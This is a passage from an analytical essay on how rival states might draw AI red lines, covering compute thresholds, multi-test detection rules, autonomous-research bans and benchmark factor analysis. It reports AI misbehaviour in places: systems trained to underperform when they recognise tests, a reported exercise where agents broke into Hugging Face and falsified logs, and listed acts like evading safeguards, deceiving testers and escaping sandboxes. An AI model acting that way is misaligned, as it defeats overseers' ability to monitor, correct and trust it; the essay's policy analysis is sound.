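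Large data centres avoid this circularity because other states can see them without being let in. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argued that a regime based on sabotage is stable only if states can see each other's projects clearly. They thought states probably could, as long as frontier training needed many thousands of advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judged that facilities with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. If someone does, they could not rule out hidden sites with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

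Chip factories are even easier to watch. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. A line drawn at chip factories also comes closer to what Schelling wanted, since a country either has a working factory for advanced chips or does not. It still needs a definition of "advanced", which the draft treaty sets at a manufacturing process of 28 nanometres or better.

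An early line forbids much harmless activity. A large data centre may only be running existing models for hospitals and banks, and MIRI accepted that its approach would delay some of AI's benefits. This raises *g* in the inequality, because B would have to give up much of an industry as well as a weapon, so A would need a heavier threat to make B comply. Scher and colleagues tried to reduce the burden by letting countries keep their chips and go on using existing models, provided that any cluster larger than 16 H100s sat in a monitored facility.

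### Compute and danger

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has made the best-known case against compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She therefore called fixed thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had neglected the thresholds' purpose, but they conceded much of her premise. Compute correlates imperfectly with prediction error, as does prediction error with ability, and ability with risk. In a simple linear chain, three correlations of 0.8 would leave a correlation of only about 0.5 between compute and risk. They also noted that specialised biological models, some of which may be dangerous, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones. If a specialised intrusion model needed similarly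 little compute, a limit on large training runs would not cover what A fears most.

They proposed using compute only as a first filter. A regulator would examine every model above the threshold and set the developer's obligations based on the results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly held that compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defended compute thresholds as perhaps the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate AI systems well, and argued that they do little harm where developers only have to register a model.

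That reply works much better for the EU's threshold than it would for A's. Few decisions carry higher stakes than whether to attack another country's data centres, so the leading defenders of compute limits have advised against using them as a single-metric red line. Hooker's objection still holds wherever crossing the line is enough to bring punishment.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if one state could prove that another had stayed under a compute limit, someone would still have to show that the limit addressed the danger.

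### Capability from other sources

B might also obtain the target capability without a large training run. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. GPT-5 was more capable, so a red line set between their compute levels would have caught only the weaker model.

How much the reversal weakens the case for compute depends on where the line is. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites an Epoch estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, more than six times the EU threshold of 10²⁵, so a line at that threshold would have caught both models. The reversal matters little for a low line, but it is a serious problem for one close to the frontier, where A would want to put it if it hoped to leave B's ordinary industry alone.

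Distillation is harder to answer. A developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets much of its ability for far less compute. The AI Act's recital would cover part of this by counting the compute used to produce synthetic training data. But if B's developers trained on the outputs of a model that a company in A had built and sold, nobody in B would have carried out the large training run. To prevent this, A would have to restrict access to its own companies' models as well as threaten B.

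Developers can also improve a model by giving it more computing power during inference, which means running the trained model. A model that works on a question for longer often gives a better answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that heavy use of inference could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. *Beyond Training* found that none of the existing compute thresholds addressed inference.

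Ord also described limits to the effect. A model's performance can level off as it gets more computing time, and getting past that point may take a lot of research. A GPT-4-level model might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference. Ord considered adding a second, smaller threshold for some systems. But he thought any threshold that included inference would be a different and harder kind of rule, because it would depend on how people used a model as well as on the model itself.

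The better reply is to limit hardware. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) noted that if inference becomes dangerous only in very large amounts, those amounts may be feasible only on big clusters, which a treaty like MIRI's would already monitor. A cap on total hardware would then cover both training and inference. The reply fails if the model is dangerous in ordinary use. Barnett wrote that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but can run afterwards on a cluster of only a few.

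### How long a safety margin lasts

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. According to Barnett, estimates of the yearly drop in required compute range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. Suppose A sets its line at one-tenth of the compute that the target capability needs today, a safety margin of 10. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, a margin of *M* lasts for log *M* / log *r* years.

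| Safety margin | Requirement falls 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

B can use up part of the margin on the first day. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be equivalent to 5 to 20 times as much training compute. A 5-fold improvement would shorten the time a 100-fold margin lasts by about 35 percent, and a 20-fold improvement would exceed a 10-fold margin immediately. In 2024, Heim and Koessler suggested a buffer of about a factor of ten for future improvements of this kind, and doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations. That buffer now looks small because OpenAI's o-series models have since made long reasoning common.

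Falling requirements weaken a hardware limit too. Scher and colleagues calculated that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, too long for most secret projects. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the same result will take a ninth of the work in two years, and those 16 chips could finish it in under three months. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, well below the size that Koopmanschap and Barten considered reliably detectable. They also estimated that roughly a million AI chips worldwide might be impossible to trace to an owner.

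The usual reply is that governments can revise the number. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that an expert panel meet regularly. In MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto.

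It is not even clear whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better methods are a reason to lower it, but they also bring more developers within reach of it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. According to Heim and Koessler, only one model on the European market had officially been reported as over that line in July 2024. A regulator can raise its threshold to keep the work manageable, but if A did so, it would permit more dangerous systems. If A left the line alone and several companies in B crossed it each month without any response, the threat would soon lose its credibility.

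A red line is also harder to revise than a law because each revision weakens B's assurance that it will be safe if it stops. Suppose A draws the line at 10²⁵ FLOP, B halts at 9 × 10²⁴, and a year later A moves the line to 3 × 10²⁴. B is now over the line even though it did what A asked. It can't easily get back under because, as Barnett noted, other states may be unable to verify that B has deleted every copy of a model. Each revision therefore gives B a reason to raise its estimate of *q*, the chance that A will respond even if B holds back.

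The threshold could fall on a schedule published in advance. If compute requirements fell threefold a year, cutting the threshold tenfold about every two years would roughly keep pace, and each new threshold would still be a power of ten, which is easy to remember. At the higher rates in Barnett's range, that schedule would fall behind within months. Barnett regarded algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and MIRI's draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods, so it no longer centres on one simple number.

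### Inspection instead of punishment

A could adopt Heim and Koessler's filter and announce that it will demand an inspection if a training run exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. An error would then do much less harm. If the model turned out to be harmless, B would have lost some time and perhaps some secrets, but A would not have started a conflict over a translation system. Hooker's objection is much weaker against a line like this, at least for models that cross it.

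The filter misses models that stay below the line, so a distilled model, or one trained in 2029 with a hundredth of the compute it would have needed in 2025, would not trigger an inspection. None of the three replies fully answers these objections. Revision and hardware limits can delay the problems for a few years if compute requirements fall slowly, and for much less time if they fall quickly.

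A would also have to decide what to do if B refused the inspectors. Baker and colleagues noted that refusing to cooperate could count as evidence of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation. A's threat would then apply to the refusal or to what the inspectors found, and the compute figure would only determine when A was entitled to request an inspection.

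## The case for several metrics, or for a line on conduct

A compute threshold that only triggers an inspection is still a single number that B can plan around. A could instead judge B's systems on several metrics at once. Or it could stop grading systems and forbid an activity, such as letting AI systems do AI research without people.

### Combining five tests

Suppose A uses five tests of dangerous abilities, such as network intrusion and weapons design, each with its own threshold. A harmless system trips each test 5 percent of the time, and a dangerous system trips it 80 percent of the time. Assume for now that errors are independent across tests. A could respond if a system trips any one of the tests, if it trips at least three, or if its average score exceeds a fixed value.

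A harmless system trips none of the five tests with a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, so the any-one rule gives a false alarm 23 percent of the time. That rule misses a dangerous system only if all five tests miss it, which happens about three times in ten thousand. Under the three-of-five rule, a false alarm requires at least three tests to trip by mistake. There are ten ways to pick exactly three tests, each with a probability of 0.05³ × 0.95². The total is about 0.1 percent, including the rarer cases where four or five tests trip.

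The average rule needs one more assumption, that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of system. The 5 and 80 percent figures then imply that the dangerous system's true score is about 2.5 standard deviations above the harmless one's, and A can put its cut-off halfway between the two scores.

| Rule | False alarms | Detection | Detection if B suppresses two tests | Detection if the system is dangerous in one field only |
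|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 23% | over 99.9% | 99% | 84% |
| Two of five | 2% | 99% | 90% | 15% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 94% | 51% | 1% |
| Average | 0.3% | 99.7% | 71% | 5% |
| Any one, stricter thresholds | 5% | 98% | 92% | 58% |

The average works very well if B doesn't interfere, but it is much less robust once B games the tests. The 71 percent assumes that B's system scores like a harmless one on the two suppressed tests, but B could make it score even lower. If B pushed both scores as far below the harmless level as a dangerous system's would be above it, detection would drop to about 5 percent, because two very low scores can cancel out three high ones. Under the counting rules, a very low score helps B no more than a mediocre one.

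The last column matters most for a state that fears one particular ability. A system that is excellent at intrusion but ordinary at everything else would almost never trigger the three-of-five rule or the average. The index in the running example has the same weakness because it averages ten benchmarks. Only the any-one rules have a good chance of catching such a specialist.

A can reduce false alarms by making each test harder to trip. If a harmless system trips each test only 1 percent of the time, the any-one rule's false alarm rate falls to 5 percent. Each test then catches only 57 percent of dangerous systems, but the five together still catch 98 percent.

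### False alarms add up

The 23 percent chance of a false alarm applies to each system B tests. If B's companies test five harmless systems in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 72 percent. In the earlier inequality, B stops short of the line only if (*p* − *q*) × *c* is greater than *g*, with *g* at 3 and *c* at 10. If A responds to every alarm, *q* is 0.72. Since *p* can't exceed 1, the left side is at most 2.8, which is less than *g*. B then does better by crossing the line, even though the tests almost never miss a dangerous system.

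Three-of-five has about a 0.6 percent chance of a false alarm each year. Even if B suppresses two tests and lowers detection to 51 percent, the left side is about 5 and B still stops. So a rule that misses half of B's disguised systems can deter B better than one that misses almost none, at least when *g* is small. With *g* at 6, three-of-five would also fail.

A also loses information if it treats one tripped test the same as five. What A should conclude from a single trip depends on what it already suspects B of building. A harmless system trips exactly one test 20 percent of the time and an undisguised dangerous one 0.6 percent of the time, so between those two, a single trip points to the harmless system. But a system that is dangerous in only one field trips exactly one test 69 percent of the time, so if A suspects B of building that kind of system, a single trip should add to its suspicion.

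A could use this information to grade its response, demanding an inspection after one trip and carrying out its threat only after three. A harmless system would then face an inspection 23 percent of the time and the threatened penalty 0.1 percent of the time. Against specialists, A would rely almost entirely on the inspection.

### Tests that fail together

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. If A runs all five tests with the same faulty harness, all five results will be wrong. If B's developers trained on data that contained leaked questions from several of the tests, those results could be wrong too.

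If the errors were perfectly correlated, the five tests would act as a single test, with 5 percent false alarms and 80 percent detection under either counting rule. If the errors are instead identical half the time and independent the other half, false alarms under the any-one rule fall from 23 to 14 percent, which helps A, but detection falls to 90 percent. Under the three-of-five rule, false alarms rise from 0.1 to 2.6 percent and detection falls from 94 to 87 percent. Correlation therefore weakens the three-of-five rule, which had looked safest, because a single shared error can now cause a false alarm.

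Suppression can be correlated too. If B trains a system to do badly whenever it recognises a test, it has probably suppressed all five benchmarks with one piece of work. A would gain more from metrics that fail in different ways, for example one benchmark, one estimate of training compute and one supervised trial on a real network. (If abilities themselves tend to rise together, extra tests of ability also add less than their number suggests.)

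### Several criteria in Iran and the EU

Calls for several metrics are older than AI red lines. In *Beyond the Red Line* (2012), Herzog, a retired Israeli brigadier general, criticised the line that Netanyahu had drawn for Iran. By his account, Iran would cross it either by accumulating enough uranium enriched to 20 percent for one bomb or by enriching to a higher level. The line already had two tests, but both concerned enriched uranium. Herzog thought that if Iran took the line seriously, it would feel immune from attack while it worked on everything else, including more low-enriched uranium, additional sites, fortification of existing ones, a new generation of centrifuges, the plutonium route and a weapons infrastructure.

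Herzog hoped instead for "multidimensional red lines" that Israel and the United States would agree on without making them public. He wanted them kept from the public because Israel's open demand for a line had forced Obama to refuse in public, and because Iran might not back down if doing so meant humiliation. But one of his conditions for a successful red line was that the other side must understand it well. Secret lines could help the two allies coordinate, but Iran wouldn't know where to stop unless someone told it privately. His proposal therefore supports using several criteria, without showing that a rival could understand them.

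The European Union has a multi-criterion rule for AI. Even if a model used less than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, the European Commission can designate it as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider:

- the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training
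- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including its autonomy and its access to tools
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end users

The Act doesn't specify how to weight its criteria or how many a model must meet. The Commission weighs them and decides, and a developer can ask it to reconsider after six months. This flexibility makes the rule hard to game by aiming just below a number. But it works because the Commission has authority over companies in the EU market, and B would not accept the same authority from its rival, A.

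The list also shows that more metrics can add little information. For an ordinary language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so three of the seven criteria largely describe one quantity. Two others measure how many people use the model, but a secret military system would have no business users and might still be the one that A feared most.

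China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 also combines criteria. It grades risk by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, according to Zheng (郑) (2026) in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A commentary in China-US Focus proposes that Washington and Beijing keep a shared, changing list of indicators and benchmarks for existential risk. A joint committee would keep updating the guidelines for testing AI agents for hazardous autonomy, power-seeking and hostility to humans.

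Each extra metric gives A and B more to negotiate. With five tests, they must agree on twenty settings (a version, harness, number of attempts and threshold for each test) before they discuss how to combine the results. Specialists have disagreed even on the much easier question of which AI accidents to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo named an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites as a likely trigger, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

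More metrics also give B more results to dispute afterwards. When an undisguised dangerous system trips the three-of-five rule, it trips exactly three tests about 22 percent of the time, and B can then overturn the finding by discrediting one of them. Discrediting two would be enough about 65 percent of the time. A finding under the any-one rule is harder to overturn, because such a system usually trips four or five tests and B would have to discredit them all.

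### A line at autonomous research

A line on conduct might avoid some of these arguments because it prohibits B from doing something, regardless of how B's systems score. The best-known candidate is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this an intelligence recursion and distinguishes it from research in which AI assists people.

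*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defended this line against critics of MAIM, the proposed regime of deterrence by sabotage. The critics had argued that neither the United States nor China was likely to gain a decisive advantage, since the two were probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a lead of a few months could become decisive if one country automated its research, because it could then scale up that research very quickly. They considered this the most plausible path to dominance and also a plausible way to lose control of the resulting AI, since people would supervise little of the work. The risk of losing control gives even B's allies a reason to object. Hendrycks and Khoja concluded that sabotage would clearly be warranted if a rival had a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation on their own.

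The line also has an advantage that Hendrycks and Khoja did not claim. Schelling thought tacit limits hold best where they mark a difference in kind, and research done without people seems to differ in kind from research that involves some.

But A may fear something that B can get without autonomous research. If A's main worry is its power grid, B could use human researchers to build a better intrusion system and never come near the line. MIRI noted that the appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* names two other critical capabilities, highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology. Adding them would cover some of these threats, but A would be back to an any-one rule with three tests, two of which measure what a system can do.

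The line would also seem less urgent to China than to the United States. Chan (2026) wrote in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies are working on self-improving AI too, but believe rapid takeoff is still a long way off because they have less computing power. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. A ban would therefore constrain American companies more than China at first. That might make it easier for Beijing to accept, but it also means the United States is the rival more likely to test the line soon. Still, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *既要防失控又不愿落后 中美AI安全治理各走各路？*, the new Chinese framework warns that the speed and direction of AI self-improvement may escape human control.

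### Forbidding what the systems do

Another kind of conduct line would apply to how AI systems behave. Li (李), in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, argued that China and the United States could draw clear red lines around high-risk behaviour, alongside a mechanism for warnings and incident reports. Li Yan heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research body affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. Zheng's account of the Chinese framework gives examples of behaviour that might qualify, such as a model acquiring resources without permission, getting around its safeguards, deceiving its testers or breaking out of an isolated environment.

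These acts are easier to recognise than a level of general ability, but nobody in B's government may have chosen them. VOA described how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. A threat against Washington could not have stopped those agents, but at most could have made the company and its regulators more careful beforehand. Deterrence works better on a decision, such as starting a fleet of autonomous researchers, than on an accident. For accidents, a duty to report probably does more good than a threat, since fear of punishment would encourage B to hide them.

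### Leaving the line vague

Some critics of MAIM argued that it could not work without clear thresholds. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that autonomous research was a usable line and, more importantly, that deterrence doesn't necessarily need precise lines fixed in advance. A state can also influence a rival's expectations through deliberate ambiguity and constant communication. If all else fails, it can use an early act of sabotage to show the rival that it has gone too far.

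Hendrycks and Khoja's main example was the American power grid. US generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody has published the exact level of destruction that would trigger this response, and no rival has taken down the grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also pointed to law, where courts apply deliberately loose words such as "reasonable". They called tax law, which relies on precise rules, particularly fragile.

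Neither example carries over easily. Rivals may have left the grid alone for other reasons, such as having little to gain from an attack in peacetime. Everyone would also know if the grid went down, whereas a fleet of AI researchers could run for weeks before another state noticed. In law, "reasonable" works because a judge eventually decides what it means, but A and B have no judge. The point about tax law, that precise rules invite people to look for gaps, is more persuasive.

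An invented example shows that ambiguity works best against a rival that is not very determined to advance. B's best system scores 70 on some measure and could reach 90. B would lose 10 if A responded. If A publishes a line at 80 and always enforces it, B advances to 80 and stops, as long as the last ten points are worth less than 10 to it. Now suppose B knows only that the line lies somewhere between 70 and 90, with every point equally likely. Each further point of progress then raises the chance of a response by 5 percentage points and B's expected loss by 0.5. If B values each point at 0.3, it stays at 70, which is a better result for A than the published line would give. If B values each point at 0.6, it goes all the way to 90, although the published line would have held it at 80.

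Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that a threat to act at "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague to influence anyone, and they expected detailed talks to make the lines clearer over time. They therefore differ from those who demand clear thresholds mainly over whether the lines must be clear from the start, which matters a great deal to a state that fears an attack next year.

### Adjusting the response as the risk changes

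Liu Chong, who directs a centre for technology and strategy at CICIR, made a different proposal in September 2026. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, Choi's (최) report for the Korean agency Newspim, describes it, drawing on the South China Morning Post. Liu thought AI was developing too quickly for anyone to set a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. He preferred to vary the level of response with the risk rather than set an abstract red line. China and the United States would start with a shared vocabulary and build trust from it, without having to share core technology or adopt the same industrial policy.

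The proposal and Li's suggestion of red lines around dangerous behaviour both came from CICIR, at almost the same time. The two may be compatible, since Li wrote about acts and Liu objected to abstract boundaries, but they suggest that CICIR has no single position on red lines.

Liu's system resembles the graded response to tripped tests and the escalation ladder in MAIM, in which a state starts with mild interference and escalates if its rival continues. But Liu's plan was for risks that both governments would manage together, and it contained no threat of punishment. It would suit two states that want to prevent an accident better than a state that wants to stop its rival from gaining an advantage.

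It wouldn't eliminate thresholds either. Liu wanted the two countries to agree on, among other things, how much autonomy counts as dangerous, which behaviours count as a security incident, and when growing risk should make developers slow or stop training. An agreement on that last point would be a threshold, even if the two governments revised it every few months. But revising it jointly would damage B's trust less than if A moved a compute line alone, because B would have agreed to the new level.

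Chinese negotiators have given similar priority to definitions. UDN's *11月AI對話…中美推風險通報機制 置更廣泛交流框架中* (2026) reports that, before the November talks, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster quoted people close to the negotiations. They wanted to discuss how to classify and grade risks, including which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, and warned that later coordination would be impossible if the two countries could not define a major risk in the same way. Huw Roberts, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Lianhe Zaobao that working out together what counts as "loss of control" would matter more than setting up a hotline.

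### Too late, and too gradual

MIRI argues that the autonomous-research line comes too late because the "breakout" time is short. In nuclear policy, that term means the time a country needs to turn permitted activity into a weapon. Businesses routinely use software that writes other software, but the same systems might soon produce a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

How serious this is depends on how fast the research would go. Hendrycks and Khoja reported that one critic, David Abecassis, expected a recursion to take days or weeks. They replied that rivals would have plenty of time, because most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. No country has run a recursion, so neither estimate has been tested directly. A would also need time for the sabotage, and MIRI doubted that sabotage would do more than delay a project. It noted that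 Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

Hendrycks and Khoja conceded that the line might be too close to superintelligence to be useful. In that case, they wrote, the inspections and other transparency measures in their plan could support earlier lines with wider safety margins. MIRI saw difficulties with earlier lines too, because developers themselves can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, and a foreign government would have to judge this from a distance, partly from spies' reports of the developers' opinions.

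B could also use salami tactics, approaching the line in steps too small to provoke a response. MIRI expected AI's help to researchers to increase smoothly, so no single month would look like the start of autonomous research.

### Counting autonomous research

Judging how close B is to the line requires measuring how much of its research AI systems do. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, has published such a measure for itself, the R&D Automation Index. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, so it was not the fully autonomous research that Hendrycks and Khoja wanted to deter.

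A threat based on a figure like this would again be a single-metric red line, with the same problem of where to put the threshold. If A chose 50 percent, B could divide human-led work into more tasks and AI-led work into fewer, which would lower AI's share without changing what anyone did. B could also put someone nominally in charge of each project to approve every decision without reading it. A threshold of 100 percent would match the word "fully" best but be the easiest to evade, since B could stay below it with just one employee approving decisions this way.

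The most important changes may happen just before the line. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), which is about 1.4 at 26 percent, 10 at 90 percent, and 100 at 99 percent. Real research would speed up less, because experiments take time and computing power. But an error of a few percentage points would still matter little at 26 percent and a great deal near 100 percent. If B's true share were 98 percent and A measured 92, A would expect a 12-fold speed-up when the real one was 50-fold. Research may therefore speed up abruptly even if the share of automated work rises as smoothly as MIRI expects.

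A could instead measure the speed of B's research, which a real supervisor would slow and a nominal one would not. But A would have to know what B's laboratories were achieving before B released anything. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models "before their release". Tests tied to release might come too late or never happen, because a laboratory could automate its research with models that it never intended to release.

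A would probably have to rely on records from inside B's companies and on B's judgement of which projects an AI system had led. Anthropic said it used its own models to make the ratings behind its figure. If B did the same, the evidence of whether B had crossed the line would come from the systems that A wanted to limit.

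## Whether AI capability is one quantity or many

If AI abilities rise together, a red line on a general index also limits intrusion skill, even without an intrusion test. But if some can rise without the others, A needs separate tests for the ones it fears.

Researchers have studied whether AI capability is one quantity or many by analyzing benchmark scores, mostly with methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability explained this.

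### Extracting a common factor

The data are a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. The usual method, principal component analysis, computes the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component. If models that do well in mathematics also do well in programming and science, a sum of all three varies a great deal because the differences add up, but if the subjects are unrelated, the sum varies less because a high score in one often offsets a low score in another. The second component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

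If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first principal component of *n* benchmarks accounts for (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)/*n* of the total variation. With ten benchmarks, that is 10 percent when *r* is 0, 55 percent when it is 0.5 and 76 percent when it is 0.73. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

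With a correlation of 0.68, knowing how B's system did on one test would let A narrow the likely range of that system's results on a test from another category by only about a quarter.

Some of the correlation also arises because models improve over time. A model from 2025 beats a model from 2019 at almost everything, so a table covering those years will show high correlations even between unrelated abilities. Suppose general progress accounts for three times as much of the variation in each benchmark as the models' individual strengths do, and those strengths are uncorrelated. Two benchmarks will then correlate at 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, but the correlation will be zero among models released in the same month. The real data are probably less extreme, though Epoch warns that wide ranges of release dates raise its figures. This matters for A because B chooses among the systems it could build this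 year.

### Evidence for one dominant factor

The closest real counterpart to the index in A's red line is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described the method behind it. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is

1/(1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

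With *α* at 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent, and a model two units above it scores 88 percent. A computer adjusts all the values until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. The method can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Unlike A's index, the ECI has no maximum.

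The formula gives each model one capability number, so it assumes a common factor. Ho and colleagues wrote that this assumption is "of course not the case" and that they made it for simplicity. The evidence for a common factor is how well the formula fits. It accounted for an average of 71 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. The capability number also accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of a measure outside the benchmark set, the "time horizon" published by the testing organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. But both measures rise over time, so they would correlate to some extent anyway.

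An earlier study, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), found an even simpler pattern, with three components accounting for about 97 percent of the variation in standard benchmark scores. It covered 77 models and seven benchmarks, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). With only seven benchmarks, three components would account for 43 percent of the variation even if the benchmarks were unrelated, so the 97 percent figure is less striking than it sounds.

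Ruan and colleagues then used the components to predict how models would do on complex tasks outside the seven benchmarks, and these predictions were more accurate than ones based on training compute or model size. This later result is more useful to A because it is good evidence that scores on tested abilities help predict untested ones, at least for models trained in the usual way.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) compared Ruan's method with its own, BenchPress, on much patchier data, with 77 percent of the scores missing. Ruan's method summarises each model by a few values taken from a fixed set of benchmarks, whereas BenchPress uses every score a model already has. The paper suggests that this difference may explain the gap between their results. If so, a few general numbers leave out information that would help predict a particular ability.

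### Evidence for several factors

Factor analysis tries to separate what tests have in common from what is specific to each. Burnell and colleagues used it in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). They had fewer models than such studies normally need, so they checked the result with a Bayesian version of the analysis. In the same year, Ilić found only one general factor.

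The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to studies that do not meet the conditions for factor analysis. One condition is that the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI systems may need a different one. The number of factors a researcher finds therefore depends partly on which tests the study includes, and a study without intrusion tests cannot find an intrusion factor.

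Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the largest recent analysis, fits neither study exactly. It analysed the data behind the ECI, using benchmarks created since 2023. The first component accounted for only about half of the variation, but its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it looked like general capability. A second component was "borderline significant" against random data, and the rest looked like noise. Epoch had to fill in many missing scores with those of similar models, which probably made the models look more alike than they are.

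Models that scored high on the second component were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title. Ho and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the errors of their formula. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

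Epoch used the result to distinguish two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers have the money to supply them. The two worlds produce almost the same benchmark scores. Epoch took the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world and developers' spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

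A single-metric red line is much safer if AI capabilities rise together because they share an underlying general ability than if they do so only because developers choose to improve them together. In the second case, the line works only as long as the rival keeps serving the same kind of customer.

Some of these specialisms seem to be choices that a developer can reverse. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the Claude models' advantage in software engineering had lasted across most generations, while their shortfall in mathematics might be closing. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general index value in mathematics.

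### Ten domains compared with a person

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, the paper uses ten equally weighted domains derived from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities.

GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 earned 9 or 10 of the 10 points in three domains but none in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. The total more than doubled between the two models, but scores in three domains did not improve.

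Principal component analysis can completely miss unevenness that all models share. If every model scores zero in memory storage, that domain adds nothing to the differences between models, so it cannot weaken the common factor. AI models can therefore differ mainly along one dimension while having very uneven abilities by human standards.

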